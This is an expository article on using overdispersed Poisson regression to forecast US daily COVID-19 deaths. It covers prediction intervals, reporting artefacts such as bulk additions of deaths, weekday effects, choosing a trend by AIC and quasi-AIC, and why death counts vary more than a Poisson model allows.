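# Overdispersed Poisson regression for forecasting daily deaths, and its prediction intervals

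## Daily death counts, the Poisson model and prediction intervals

Overdispersed Poisson regression is a statistical method for counts that vary more around their average than the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts, allows. Forecasters apply it to daily deaths, either to project an epidemic a few weeks ahead or to estimate how many people would have died in a period if nothing unusual had happened. The forecast is a range with a probability, such as a 95% probability of between 1,500 and 2,300 deaths next Tuesday. The method adds one parameter to plain Poisson regression, whose ranges are too narrow for such counts.

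### Daily deaths and the running total

Forecasters of deaths usually predict both the number of deaths on each future day and the running total at some later date, which equals the total so far plus the deaths on every day in between. People who staff hospitals need the daily figure, while public debate tends to focus on the total. In May 2020, for example, one question was whether US deaths from COVID-19 would pass 100,000 by Memorial Day.

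Kim, Lieberman and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction Regions for Poisson and Over-Dispersed Poisson Regression Models*, used the deaths reported each day from March 1 to May 15, 2020, when the total was 85,906, to forecast the total 17 days later. They modelled the daily counts and added up the forecasts because each running total includes the one before it, so consecutive totals cannot be independent. They left out infections because case counts depended on how much testing the country did, and because a forecast using them would have needed case counts for late May, which were not available on May 15. Their only inputs were day number and day of the week, which are known for any future date.

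*Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality* also scores forecasts of new deaths and total deaths separately, at each forecast horizon.

### The Poisson distribution

Take a country of 330 million people, and suppose that on a given day each of them has a chance of about 3 in a million of dying from a particular disease, whatever happens to the others. On average about 1,000 people die. The number who actually die varies from day to day, and because the population is so large and the individual chance so small, it follows the Poisson distribution almost exactly. The probability of exactly k deaths is

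P(Y = k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

where λ is the expected count, here 1,000. The population and the individual chance no longer appear in the formula; only their product matters. The distribution takes its name from the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, who published it in 1837. Ladislaus Bortkiewicz showed in 1898 that it fitted the numbers of Prussian soldiers killed by horse kicks.

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, and the example shows why. Whether one person dies is a yes-or-no event with probability p, which has variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent events add, so the variance for N people is Np(1 − p), which is λ(1 − p). With p at 3 in a million and a mean of 1,000, the variance is 999.997. The total will still be close to Poisson if p differs widely between people, such as the old and the young, as long as every p is small and the deaths are independent.

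The standard deviation is therefore the square root of the expected count. For large counts the distribution is close to a normal curve, so about 95% of outcomes fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean:

| Expected count | Standard deviation | 95% range | Distance from mean to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 80 to 120 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 938 to 1,062 | 6% |
| 2,500 | 50 | 2,402 to 2,598 | 4% |
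| 10,000 | 100 | 9,804 to 10,196 | 2% |

The last column matters most. For a large country, the Poisson distribution allows very little variation relative to the expected count. If 2,500 deaths are expected, 2,700 is four standard deviations above the mean, and a day with at least that many should occur less than once in fifty years of such days.

Kim and colleagues justify the Poisson distribution on the grounds that COVID-19 deaths were rare. To die of the disease, a person had first to catch it, which was still uncommon in the population as a whole, and then to be among the fewer than 2% of infected people who died. The CDC, the US public health agency, reasons similarly in its standards for mortality statistics. It treats deaths as infrequent events that follow a Poisson distribution, gives a count of D deaths a standard error of √D, and calls the resulting variances conservative. They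 are conservative compared with the binomial variance, which is smaller by a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability of death. But the Poisson model also assumes that deaths are independent, which may not hold for a contagious disease.

### Poisson regression

A single λ will not do for an epidemic, where the expected count moves from day to day. Poisson regression gives each day its own:

log λₜ = xₜβ

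Here xₜ is a row of known numbers that describe day t: a 1, the day number, and perhaps the square of the day number or a marker that is 1 on Sundays and 0 otherwise. β is a column of coefficients that the forecaster estimates, and xₜβ is the sum of each number times its coefficient. The count on day t follows a Poisson distribution with mean exp(xₜβ). Roback and Legler's textbook chapter *Poisson Regression* gives one reason for the logarithm: a straight line for λ itself would drop below zero somewhere, and an expected count cannot be negative.

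The logarithm also makes effects multiply, which suits epidemics. If log λₜ = β₀ + 0.02t, the expected count is multiplied by e^0.02, or about 1.02, each day. It therefore grows about 2% a day and doubles in log 2 / 0.02 days, about 35. With a coefficient of −0.02, it halves in the same time. A coefficient of −0.3 on the Sunday marker multiplies Sunday's expected count by e^−0.3, or about 0.74, so Sundays come out about 26% below the baseline weekday.

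Poisson regression takes the logarithm of the expected count, not of the observed count, so it can include days with zero deaths. The US series has such a day on March 20, 2020, between days with 42 and 110 deaths. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a forecaster who fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the counts would have to drop or alter that day. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 50 gives a zero count a tiny but positive probability, so the model can still be fitted.

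To estimate β, the forecaster looks for the values that make the observed series most probable. The probability of the whole series, as a function of β, is the likelihood. If the days are independent it is a product of Poisson probabilities, one for each day, and its logarithm is a sum:

ℓ(β) = Σₜ [ yₜ · xₜβ − exp(xₜβ) ] + constant

where yₜ is the observed count and the constant does not involve β. The first term grows when the model puts high expected counts on days with many deaths. The second is a charge for high expected counts on any day. At the maximum the two balance, and setting the derivative to zero gives

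Σₜ (yₜ − λₜ) xₜ = 0

with one equation for each coefficient. No algebraic formula solves these equations in general, but the log-likelihood is concave, so there is no false peak to get stuck on, and standard software such as R's glm function finds the maximum by repeated small corrections.

The 1 in each row forces the fitted counts to add up to exactly the observed total, and the Sunday marker does the same for Sundays. When Kim and colleagues fitted their model to data through June 1, the fitted cumulative total on the last day was 104,383, the number of deaths reported by then. They note that the estimating equation guarantees this match. A fitted cumulative curve that ends on the last data point is therefore no evidence that the model will forecast well.

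### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

Suppose the expected count has held steady and deaths averaged 1,000 a day over 25 days. With no trend to fit, the equation above gives this average as the estimate of λ. A forecaster can ask what the expected count is or how many people will die tomorrow, and the answers are very different.

For the expected count, the standard error of the average is √(1,000/25), or 6.3, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 988 to 1,012. This is a range for λ, a fixed number that nobody ever observes. Tomorrow's deaths will scatter around λ with a variance of about 1,000, and the uncertainty about λ itself adds another 40. The standard deviation is √1,040, or 32.2, and the 95% prediction interval runs from 937 to 1,063. (A plug-in interval, which treats the estimate as if it were exactly known, runs from 938 to 1,062.)

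More data does not close the gap between the two kinds of interval. With 2,500 days instead of 25, the confidence interval would shrink to 999 to 1,001, but the prediction interval would stay at 938 to 1,062, because a better estimate of λ does not reduce the random variation in daily deaths. A forecaster who used the confidence interval from 25 days of data as a prediction interval would find only about three in ten new daily counts inside it.

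Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, uses "confidence interval" for fixed but unknown parameters and "prediction interval" for future values, but notes that some forecasting texts call both "confidence intervals". Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2022), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, trace an interval for a new observation to Ronald Fisher in 1935, and the term "prediction interval" to a 1953 paper by Proschan. The band that a plotting function draws around a fitted curve is often a confidence band rather than a prediction band.

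### Nominal level, coverage and horizon

The nominal level of a prediction interval is the probability the forecaster states, such as 95%. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval. Tian and colleagues call a method exact if its coverage probability equals the nominal level for all values of the true parameters, and conservative if its coverage probability is never below the nominal level. A method for counts can rarely be exact without added randomisation, because counts are whole numbers and their probabilities seldom add up to exactly 95%.

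Kim and colleagues used simulation to estimate the coverage of prediction intervals. In each setting, they repeated the same steps 10,000 times: they drew data from a known Poisson regression, built the interval, and drew the outcome. In one setting with 30 observations, an interval that ignored the error in the estimated coefficients had coverage 3 to 4 percentage points below its nominal 95%. That is close to a best case for the method, since the simulated data came from the model they fitted.

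The harder test is to compare published intervals with later outcomes. The method in *Joint COVID-19 and influenza-like illness forecasts in the United States* produced nominal 95% intervals for US states that covered 91% of outcomes one week ahead and 89% two weeks ahead, so they missed about twice as often as they should have.

It also matters whether the misses fall above or below the interval. *Modeling and forecasting the COVID‐19 pandemic time‐series data* explains that a 95% interval should have 2.5% of outcomes below it and 2.5% above, and an 80% interval should have 10% on each side. An interval with perfect coverage would still be a poor guide for a hospital if every outcome it missed were above it. The paper compared forecasts of cumulative deaths and found that most models had difficulty producing reliable intervals in the later months of 2020.

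The horizon is the number of days between the last observation and the day being forecast. Kim and colleagues' forecast for June 1, made from data through May 15, has a horizon of 17 days. Chatfield insists that forecasters state the horizon together with the date of the forecast, because the errors of nearly all methods grow as the horizon lengthens.

With a logarithmic link, errors in the expected count can grow very fast. Suppose the expected count today is 1,000 and the fitted growth rate is 2% a day, while the true rate is 3%. Tomorrow's forecast will be too low by 10 deaths, which is small compared with the Poisson range of about 63 either way. After 17 days the model gives an expected count of 1,405, while the true expected count is 1,665. The gap is then 260, compared with a Poisson range of 73 either way.

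Chatfield warns that giving each day in a run of forecasts a 95% interval does not mean there is a 95% chance that all the intervals hold. Over 17 independent days, the chance that at least one count falls outside its interval is 1 − 0.95^17, or 58%.

### What a plain Poisson interval takes for granted

A prediction interval from plain Poisson regression has its nominal coverage only under certain conditions, one of which is that the variance of each day's count equals its mean. For daily death counts, the variance is usually much larger than the mean, which is why there are overdispersed versions of the model.

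The model also assumes that the days are independent once it has accounted for the trend. A heat wave or a backlog of death certificates can keep deaths above the trend for several days in a row. Then 76 days of data contain less information than 76 independent observations would, and the standard errors of the coefficients are too small. Forecasts of the running total are affected more, because deviations in the same direction add up instead of partly cancelling.

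The last condition is that the model has the right trend, for both the observed days and the days being forecast. Prediction intervals allow for error in the estimated coefficients, but they assume that the forecaster chose the right curve. Chatfield reports that nominal 95% intervals typically miss more than 5% of outcomes, and lists a wrong model and changes in the world among the reasons. In one of Chatfield's examples, ten econometric models used data up to 1980 to forecast the 1990 oil price. Their forecasts differed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. An audit of the exercise attributed only about 20% of the total uncertainty to what remained after a model was chosen, which is normally all that an interval includes. For US deaths in the spring of 2020, Kim and colleagues list early reopening, mutations of the virus, new treatments and changes in the definition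 of a COVID-19 death among the things that could change the trend. A regression on past daily counts has no term for any of these.

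## Preparing the daily series and choosing the trend

Kim and colleagues used 76 daily US counts, ending on May 15, 2020, from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the EU's public health agency. ECDC epidemiologists screened up to 400 sources from 196 countries for the latest figures, daily until December 2020 and weekly after that. A forecaster has to make several decisions before fitting a model to these counts, and some of those decisions change the forecast.

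### Date of report and date of death

The file lists each day's figure under the next day's date. According to ECDC's *COVID-19 situation update for the EU/EEA and the UK* (2020), the agency collected its data between 6:00 and 10:00 Central European Time, which is midnight to 4 a.m. in New York, so the newest US figure was for the day that had just ended. The count for May 15 covers May 14, and a forecast for June 1 predicts the total at the end of May 31. The shift does no harm to a model that uses only this file, but it matters when adding case counts from another source.

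A bigger issue is that these counts are by date of report, so a death on a Saturday may be counted on Tuesday. Bergman, Sella and colleagues (2020), in *Oscillations in U.S. COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality Data*, found a clear 7.0-day cycle in US deaths by date of report. They found no clear cycle in New York City and Los Angeles, which date deaths by when they occurred. Gallagher, Creswell and colleagues (2025), in *Identification and attribution of weekly periodic biases*, made a cleaner comparison, because the UK publishes the same deaths both ways. They found a very strong weekly cycle by date of report and no evidence of one by date of death (p = 0.42).

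When deaths are counted by date of death, the most recent days are incomplete. Suppose 1,000 people die every day, and 40% of deaths reach the database on the same day, 70% within one day, 90% within two and all within three. The last four counts in the series would then be 1,000, 900, 700 and 400, and a trend fitted to them would fall steeply even though the daily number of deaths had not changed. The forecaster can drop the last few days, which lengthens the forecast horizon, or estimate the missing deaths from past reporting delays, which is called nowcasting. *Nowcasting CoVID-19 Deaths in England by Age and Region* (Seaman, Samartsidis and colleagues, 2020) applies nowcasting to English data.

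The date of report is the right choice for forecasting the total that newspapers will print on June 1, since that total will count the deaths reported by then. The date of death is better for judging whether deaths have started to fall.

Published counts can also change later. *Modeling and forecasting the COVID‐19 pandemic time‐series data* documents a data release for New York State with a spike of 4,445 deaths in May 2020, and another with a large negative count followed by a large positive one at the end of June. Poisson regression cannot take a negative count. Saving a dated copy of the data with every forecast is worthwhile, because otherwise nobody can tell later whether a miss came from the model or from a revision.

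### The weekday pattern

In the fit by Kim and colleagues, Sunday had the lowest counts, followed by Monday, Saturday and Friday. Tuesday and Thursday were nearly equal, and Wednesday was highest. The dates in the file are one day late, so the low Sunday and Monday counts are what the states reported on Saturday and Sunday.

Slater, Brown and Rosenthal, in *Forecasting subnational COVID-19 mortality*, found a similar pattern in the US. They compared their estimates for Canada with historical Canadian deaths from heart and lung disease, which varied by only a few percent over the week and did not jump on Tuesdays. They therefore thought reporting was a more likely explanation than a real difference in when people die.

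The weekly pattern differs between countries and sources. Gallagher and colleagues point out that the low days in Israel are Friday and Saturday. Manzoor and Redelmeier (2023), in *COVID-19 deaths on weekends*, found that deaths in the World Health Organization's database were higher at weekends than on weekdays. A lag between national reports and the database could explain this. A forecaster should therefore estimate day-of-week effects from the series being forecast, not from another one.

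Leaving out weekday effects adds noise and can also tilt the trend at the end of the series. A trend that responds to recent days tips downward if the data end on a Monday, because the last two counts are both low, and upward if they end on a Thursday. Slater and colleagues compared forecasts from 14 dates between April 1 and June 25, 2020, and measured how much of each interval lay inside the previous one. This overlap measures how steady the forecasts were, not how accurate. Their model with weekday effects had the most overlap in 8 of the 13 comparisons, the same model without them in 3, and the model of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a widely cited US forecasting group, in 2.

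The usual remedy is an indicator variable for each day of the week except one, which adds six coefficients, a lot for only three or four weeks of data. *A semi-parametric, state-space compartmental model with time-dependent parameters* describes a version that needs only two, because it puts the days into three groups for death reports: Sunday and Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and Thursday to Saturday.

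Smoothing the series with a seven-day average before fitting is wrong for this purpose. Gallagher and colleagues note that it delays the appearance of changes in the trend. It also removes information that a prediction interval needs. An average of seven independent counts has a seventh of the variance of one count, and neighbouring averages are strongly correlated because they share six of their seven days.

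### A zero and two bulk additions

Kim and colleagues call the zero count on March 20 highly suspect, and the 110 deaths recorded the next day may well include deaths from both days. They kept the zero in the data. It has little effect on a Poisson regression, because days with small expected counts get little weight, but it would be a far worse outlier in a regression on log(count + 1).

The bulk additions matter more. On April 14, New York City began to count people who had probably died of COVID-19 but had never been tested. *Death toll soars after New York City counts 'probable' fatalities* (Matthews, Sisak and Villeneuve, 2020) reported that this added 3,778 deaths at once. These deaths entered the ECDC file on April 16, when the count was 4,928, the highest in the series. The counts on the days before and after were 2,408 and 2,299. On June 25, New Jersey added 1,854 probable deaths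 after a review of death certificates, according to *New Jersey adds 1,854 probable coronavirus deaths to total after review* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020). NJ Spotlight (2020), a local news service, reported that these deaths went back as far as March 4. The ECDC count for June 26 was 2,437. The New Jersey addition came too late to affect a forecast made on May 15, but it affects any forecast made in July.

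Kim and colleagues kept the April addition in their May forecast. This distorted the trend, because a single very high count pulls the fitted curve up around it and leaves the surrounding days below the curve. Between April 8 and April 20, 10 of the 13 counts were below their fitted values, which they think may be due to this one day. The addition also inflates the estimate of the extra variance, which widens every interval.

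Dropping April 16 solves both problems. Regression does not need consecutive days, so the model can be fitted to the other 75. That day's deaths remain in the known total from which a cumulative forecast starts.

Adding an indicator variable that is 1 on April 16 and 0 otherwise gives the same trend as dropping that day. As with the Sunday marker, the fitted count has to match the observed one, here 4,928, so the day has no influence on the other coefficients. The indicator is more convenient when the fitted total has to match the published total, and it gives an estimate of how large the bump was.

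The last option is to spread the addition over earlier days in proportion to the deaths already reported on each day, as Kim and colleagues did for their July forecast. If the addition is A and the other deaths up to that day total T, every earlier count is multiplied by 1 + A/T. New Jersey's 1,854 deaths increase the earlier counts by about 1.5%, since the national total was 128,062 by July 2. The forecast total for July 16 was 143,272 with both additions left in place and 146,055 with both spread out.

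Spreading is the only option that puts the deaths on roughly the right dates, but the national proportions are a crude guide because the deaths New York City added all occurred there. The city's own deaths by date would be a better template. KFF Health News' *New York City's Death Toll Jumps By More Than 3,700* gives city figures for March 11 to April 13, when the outbreak there was at its worst. The file may also have another problem, since subtracting all 3,778 deaths from April 16 leaves 1,150, only about half the count on the day before or after.

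For estimating the trend, an indicator for the day of a bulk addition is the safest default, and spreading the added deaths over earlier days is better if good dates are available. Neither method predicts the next bulk addition. The two so far came to 5,632 deaths, or 4.4% of the total on July 2, and a forecast of the reported total will miss by a similar amount if another state revises its records. It is better to tell readers that the forecast excludes such revisions than to rely on an inflated variance to cover them.

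### Trends and what they do after the last day

Trends that look alike over the 76 observed days can part sharply after May 15.

The easiest trend to fit is a polynomial in time, where log λₜ is a weighted sum of powers of the day number plus the weekday terms. Degree 1 gives growth or decline at a constant rate. Degree 2, with a negative squared term, gives a bell curve that falls as fast as it rose. Slater and colleagues point out that US deaths rose much faster than they fell, which the bell curve in IHME's first model could not reproduce. Degree 3 can produce a slow decline, but typically with a positive cubic term, which eventually makes the curve rise again.

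Beyond the data, the highest power of a polynomial trend dominates the forecast. If the day number is rescaled so that March 1 is −1 and May 15 is 1, then June 1 is 1.45. If the coefficient of the highest power is too large by 0.05 and the others are correct, the expected count on May 15 is about 5% too high for any degree. On June 1, the error for degree 5 is 0.05 × 1.45⁵ on the log scale, so the forecast is 38% too high. For degree 9, the forecast is more than four times what it should be.

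Kim and colleagues show a simulated case of the same kind, with 30 observations, a cubic trend and a new point well outside the observed range. The outcome at that point was below 50. An interval that ignored the error in the coefficients ran from 257 to 323. An interval that allowed for the error ran from 0 to 1,100, which contained the outcome but was too wide to be useful as a forecast.

A simpler choice is to assume constant growth over a recent window, by fitting a straight line for log λₜ to the last few weeks. A straight line cannot predict a turning point, but it also cannot shoot up or down as fast as a ninth-power term can. A longer window gives a more precise growth rate, but it may include a period when growth was different. With an expected count of 1,500 a day and a variance 65 times the mean, which is about right for this series, 14 days of data give a standard error of 1.4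 percentage points for the daily growth rate, and the expected count 17 days ahead is uncertain by a factor of about 1.4 either way. With 28 days, the standard error is 0.5 points and the factor is 1.17.

A spline is a chain of low-degree polynomials that join smoothly at points called knots, so it can follow a complicated past without high powers. After the last day of data, an ordinary cubic spline continues its last cubic piece, so it has the same risks as any cubic. A natural spline becomes a straight line beyond the last knot, which on the log scale means a constant growth rate, set mostly by the final stretch of data. Kim and colleagues mention splines as a possible improvement but did not try them.

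*Modeling and forecasting the COVID‐19 pandemic time‐series data* builds a flexible trend from many short straight segments and damps it when extrapolating, so that the growth rate shrinks further into the forecast. Growth of 2% a day raises the expected count by 40% in 17 days, but by only 16% if the growth rate shrinks by a tenth each day.

Slater and colleagues used a skewed bell curve, which rises quickly and declines slowly to a small constant level. The curve extrapolates sensibly if there is a single wave. Their forecasts for the US were too low throughout July and August, which they attributed to states loosening their restrictions.

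The regression can use other data instead of the date to model the trend. Deaths follow cases by roughly two weeks, so one option is the logarithm of cases 14 days earlier. Those cases are already recorded for the first 14 days of the forecast, but the last three days of a 17-day forecast require predicted cases. The ratio of deaths to earlier cases also changes over time. In the US it fell steadily until early July 2020, and expanded testing may explain part of the decline. A regression fitted to April's ratio would have predicted too many deaths from June's cases.

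### Models driven by past counts

In all the forms above except the one based on cases, the expected count depends only on the date. It can depend on recent deaths instead. Liboschik, Fokianos and Fried (2017), in *tscount*, describe an R package for such models. The simplest has the form

λₜ = β₀ + β₁Yₜ₋₁ + α₁λₜ₋₁

where Yₜ₋₁ is yesterday's count and λₜ₋₁ yesterday's expected count. More lags are possible, and a lag of seven days can pick up a weekly pattern that drifts. The count itself may be Poisson or, to allow for extra variance, negative binomial.

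If β₁ + α₁ is below 1, the series has a stable long-run mean of β₀ / (1 − β₁ − α₁), and forecasts return to it. With β₀ = 100, β₁ = 0.3 and α₁ = 0.6, the mean is 1,000. If tomorrow's expected count is 2,000, the forecast for 16 days after that is 1,185. Returning to the mean is reasonable for ordinary mortality in a country with a steady death rate. It is arbitrary for an epidemic, because the long-run mean has no meaning when deaths have gone from zero to thousands in six weeks. A log-linear version takes covariates more easily, so a forecaster can add a time trend, but must then choose which trend to use.

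Reporting artefacts do more harm in these models. With β₁ = 0.3, an artefact that adds 2,500 deaths to the count for April 16 raises the expected count for April 17 by 750, although nobody is at greater risk. The day cannot be dropped, because the next day's equation needs a value for it. Liboschik and colleagues treat such artefacts as interventions and model them with extra covariates, but replacing the count with a corrected one is simpler.

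The main advantage is in forecasts several days ahead. A run of unexpectedly high counts raises the next forecasts, and simulated paths carry this effect forward, so the uncertainty grows with the horizon. A model with a fixed trend and independent days cannot carry the effect forward.

### Choosing the degree of the polynomial

Kim and colleagues compared polynomials of degree 1 to 9 with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard score for choosing between models:

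AIC = −2ℓ + 2k

Here ℓ is the maximized log-likelihood and k is the number of coefficients. A lower value of the criterion is better. An extra coefficient never lowers ℓ and nearly always raises it, even if the new term is unrelated to the trend, so the criterion includes a penalty of 2k. With an intercept and six weekday terms, k is 7 plus the degree of the trend.

The AIC values in the table are theirs. The last two columns, calculated from those values, show the rise in 2ℓ from adding each new power when the weekday terms are included, and the quasi-AIC, a version of the AIC for overdispersed counts.

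| Degree | AIC without weekdays | AIC with weekdays | Rise in 2ℓ from the new power | Quasi-AIC with weekdays, φ = 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43,756 | 40,751 | | 642.7 |
| 2 | 12,290 | 8,504 | 32,248 | 148.6 |
| 3 | 8,552 | 5,117 | 3,389 | 98.4 |
| 4 | 8,487 | 5,099 | 21 | 100.1 |
| 5 | 8,372 | 4,890 | 211 | 98.9 |
| 6 | 8,374 | 4,876 | 16 | 100.6 |
| 7 | 8,374 | 4,867 | 11 | 102.4 |
| 8 | 8,217 | 4,798 | 71 | 103.3 |
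| 9 | 7,918 | 4,601 | 199 | 102.3 |

With weekday terms, the AIC falls with each increase in degree and is lowest at degree 9. Kim and colleagues chose degree 5 because they judged that the AIC levelled off there, and because the curves of degree 8 and 9 gave highly unstable predictions. Their judgement was sound. The AIC was lowest at degree 9 because they computed it as if the counts were Poisson.

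If the counts are Poisson, a useless coefficient raises 2ℓ by about 1 on average, which is less than the AIC's penalty of 2, and it lowers the AIC only about 16% of the time. If the variance is φ times the mean, the random deviations are larger, so a useless coefficient raises 2ℓ by about φ on average, while the penalty is still 2. With φ = 65, it lowers the AIC about 86% of the time, so choosing the trend by AIC will nearly always lead to a more complicated curve.

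The quasi-AIC corrects for this by dividing the log-likelihood by the dispersion factor:

QAIC = −2ℓ/φ + 2k

The quasi-AIC needs a value for φ, which can be estimated from the published AIC. The usual practice is to take φ from the most complicated model in the comparison, here degree 9. That model has an AIC of 4,601 and 16 coefficients, so −2ℓ is 4,601 − 32 = 4,569. Part of this would remain even if the expected count matched the observed count every day, because a Poisson distribution gives any single value a small probability. That part is about log(2πy) for a day with y deaths, or at most 674 over 76 days with an average of 1,130 deaths. The remaining misfit is at least 4,569 − 674 = 3,895. Dividing by the 60 residual degrees of freedom (76 days minus 16 coefficients) gives 65, where a true Poisson series would give about 1. The same calculation for degree 5 gives 65.5. These are slight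 underestimates, because the days with few deaths in early March make the 674 too large, but φ cannot be above 4,569/60, or about 76.

With φ = 65, degree 5 scores 98.9 and degree 9 scores 102.3, so the ranking reverses in favour of degree 5, as it does for any φ above 37. The fourth, sixth, seventh and eighth powers raise 2ℓ by between 11 and 71, about as much as useless terms would. At degree 5, the weekday terms raise 2ℓ by 3,495, or 54 after dividing by 65, well above their penalty of 12.

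Degree 3 has a slightly better quasi-AIC than degree 5, though, at 98.4. The gap of half a point is effectively a tie, and the order would reverse if φ were below 58. Adding the fifth power raises 2ℓ by 211, or 3.3 after dividing by φ, and a useless term would raise it at least that much about 7% of the time.

April 16 also strongly affects φ. If the fitted curve gives about 2,400 deaths for that day, the recorded 4,928 contributes about 2,000 to the misfit, roughly half of the total. Giving the day an indicator would lower φ considerably. It would also change the log-likelihoods, so the models would have to be refitted and compared again. The bulk addition should therefore be dealt with before choosing the degree.

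Both criteria measure how well a curve fits the observed dates, so curves that tie on them may still give different forecasts for June. It makes sense to extrapolate the degree 3 and degree 5 curves and compare them, because a prediction interval from either one leaves out the difference between them. A more direct test is to forecast dates that already have counts. On May 15, a forecaster could fit each candidate to the data through May 1, forecast the next 14 days and compare the forecasts with the recorded counts. Repeating this from several earlier dates guards against picking a curve that happened to suit one fortnight, although a series that starts in March leaves room for few repeats.

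## Why deaths vary more than a Poisson count, and three ways to model it

The misfit between the fitted curves and the US series is about 65 times what Poisson counts would produce. Some of it comes from reporting, mainly the bulk addition of deaths on April 16. But even with perfect records, the counts would be overdispersed, because a Poisson distribution requires a fixed rate for each day and independent deaths, and neither condition quite holds.

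### Where the extra variance comes from

Suppose the true rate moves from day to day for reasons the regression leaves out, such as a cold snap or a shortage of hospital staff. Call the day's rate Λ, with mean λ and variance τ². For a given Λ the count is Poisson, so its mean and variance both equal Λ. By the law of total variance, the overall variance is the average variance at a given rate plus the variance of the rate itself:

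Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | Λ)] + Var(E[Y | Λ]) = E[Λ] + Var(Λ) = λ + τ²

The variance is λ + τ², where λ is the Poisson variance and τ² is the overdispersion. If the expected count for a country is 1,000 deaths and the rate has a standard deviation of 10%, or 100 deaths, the variance is 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,000, and the standard deviation is 105 instead of 32. In a district with 10 expected deaths, the same 10% adds only 1 to a variance of 10, which is too little to notice. Deaths in small places can therefore look Poisson even when deaths in the whole country do not.

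Deaths also come in clusters, for example when an outbreak kills several residents of one nursing home. Let the number of clusters on a day be Poisson with mean μ, and let M be the number of deaths in a cluster, independent from one cluster to the next. The expected count is μE[M], and the law of total variance gives

Var(Y) = μ Var(M) + μ E[M]² = μ E[M²]

so the ratio of variance to mean is E[M²]/E[M]. If nine clusters in ten are single deaths and one in ten is an outbreak with 11 deaths, the average size is 2 and the average squared size is 13, which makes the ratio 6.5. It stays at 6.5 whether there are ten clusters a day or a thousand. Clusters of this kind make the variance a fixed multiple of the expected count, whereas a rate that fluctuates by a fixed percentage adds a term that grows with the square of the expected count.

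In a large population, even a tiny correlation between deaths makes the variance much larger than the mean. If each of N people dies with the same small probability and the correlation between any two people's deaths is ρ, the variance of the death count is about λ(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where λ is the mean. In a population of 330 million, a correlation of two in ten million makes the variance 67 times the mean.

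Differences between places or groups of people do not make total deaths vary more than a Poisson count. If one state expects 400 deaths tomorrow and another expects 1, and the two counts are independent Poisson counts, their sum is Poisson with mean 401. Kobak (2022), in *Underdispersion*, makes the same point about regions, sexes and age groups. A non-uniform population with steady, independent risks still produces a Poisson total, although Mirmomeni, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on “Predicting the mortality due to covid-19 by the next month”*, cite non-uniform populations when they argue against the Poisson distribution for COVID-19 deaths.

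The variance of the national count depends on whether the states' death rates change from day to day, and whether they change together. Suppose 50 states each have an expected count of 20 deaths a day, and each state's rate fluctuates with a standard deviation of 25%. If the states fluctuate independently, the variance of the national count is 1,000 + 50 × 5² = 2,250, a little over twice the mean. If they all rise and fall together, it is 1,000 + 250² = 63,500, or 63.5 times the mean. A national variance-to-mean ratio as high as 65 therefore points to causes that affect many states on the same day, or to a few very large reporting errors.

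A gamma-distributed rate gives a negative binomial count, and so does a certain kind of contagion in which each event makes the next one more likely (UNC's *Lecture 12*, 2012). You therefore cannot tell the cause of the extra variation from the shape of the distribution.

### Estimating φ from the residuals

The usual estimate of the dispersion factor φ compares each squared deviation with the variance that a Poisson count would have:

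φ̂ = [1 / (n − k)] Σₜ (yₜ − λ̂ₜ)² / λ̂ₜ

Here n is the number of days, k is the number of coefficients and λ̂ₜ is the fitted count. The sum is Pearson's chi-square statistic. For Poisson counts each term averages about 1, so φ̂ should be close to 1.

This example uses one invented week of daily deaths and a regression with two coefficients, an intercept and a weekend marker. Under the Poisson equations, the fitted counts for each group of days must add up to that group's observed total, so the fitted count is 1,000 on each weekday and 800 on each weekend day.

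| Day | Deaths | Fitted count | Deviation | Deviation² / fitted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 940 | 1,000 | −60 | 3.600 |
| Tuesday | 1,060 | 1,000 | 60 | 3.600 |
| Wednesday | 1,010 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.100 |
| Thursday | 1,070 | 1,000 | 70 | 4.900 |
| Friday | 920 | 1,000 | −80 | 6.400 |
| Saturday | 770 | 800 | −30 | 1.125 |
| Sunday | 830 | 800 | 30 | 1.125 |

The last column adds up to 20.85. Dividing by 7 − 2 = 5 gives φ̂ = 4.17, so the variance is about four times the Poisson variance and the standard deviation about twice the Poisson one.

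An estimate from one week is very rough. When the deviations are close to normal, φ̂ has a relative standard error of about √(2/(n − k)), which is 63% here. The formula gives 18% for the US series, which has 76 days and 12 coefficients, but it doesn't hold there because April 16 dominates the sum, probably adding about 42 to φ̂.

### The variance of a trending series

Dividing the variance of the raw counts by their mean overstates the dispersion, because the raw variance includes the gap between weekdays and weekends, which the regression already explains. In the invented week this gives 13.7 instead of 4.17. A trend can make the error much larger.

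Terefe and Zewudie (2021), in *Trend Analysis and Predictions of Coronavirus Disease 2019 in Ethiopia*, report a mean of 7.45 daily deaths from March 2020 to March 2021 and a variance of 45.21, a variance-to-mean ratio of 6.07. Most of that variance comes from changes in the average, which rose from 0.1 deaths a day in April to 17.3 in August. Their monthly means and standard deviations give a fairer ratio for each month. In August the standard deviation was 5.80, so the ratio was 5.80²/17.26, or 1.9. The ratio was between 1.5 and 3.6 in every month except March, when it was 8.8 because the March figures combine the first days of the epidemic in 2020 with the much worse March of 2021.

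Pooling the 11 other months gives a φ of about 2.1, which is the Pearson estimate for a regression with a separate expected count for each month. Trend still accounts for some of that overdispersion, since deaths rose within July. Ethiopia's deaths were overdispersed, and Terefe and Zewudie were right to prefer a negative binomial regression, which had an AIC 300 points lower than a Poisson regression with the same month markers. But setting φ to 6.07 would make a forecaster's prediction intervals about 70% too wide.

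The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Modeling count data* distinguishes real overdispersion from apparent overdispersion. A missing trend is a standard cause of the apparent kind. Breheny argues in lecture notes on regression that when data vary more than the model can explain, "the most likely explanation is a bad model". In Breheny's example, a negative binomial regression scored much better than a Poisson regression on the usual measures of fit, but its estimates were worse. Adding a squared term to the Poisson regression removed the overdispersion. A forecaster should therefore model the trend and weekday effects properly and deal with outliers before interpreting φ̂.

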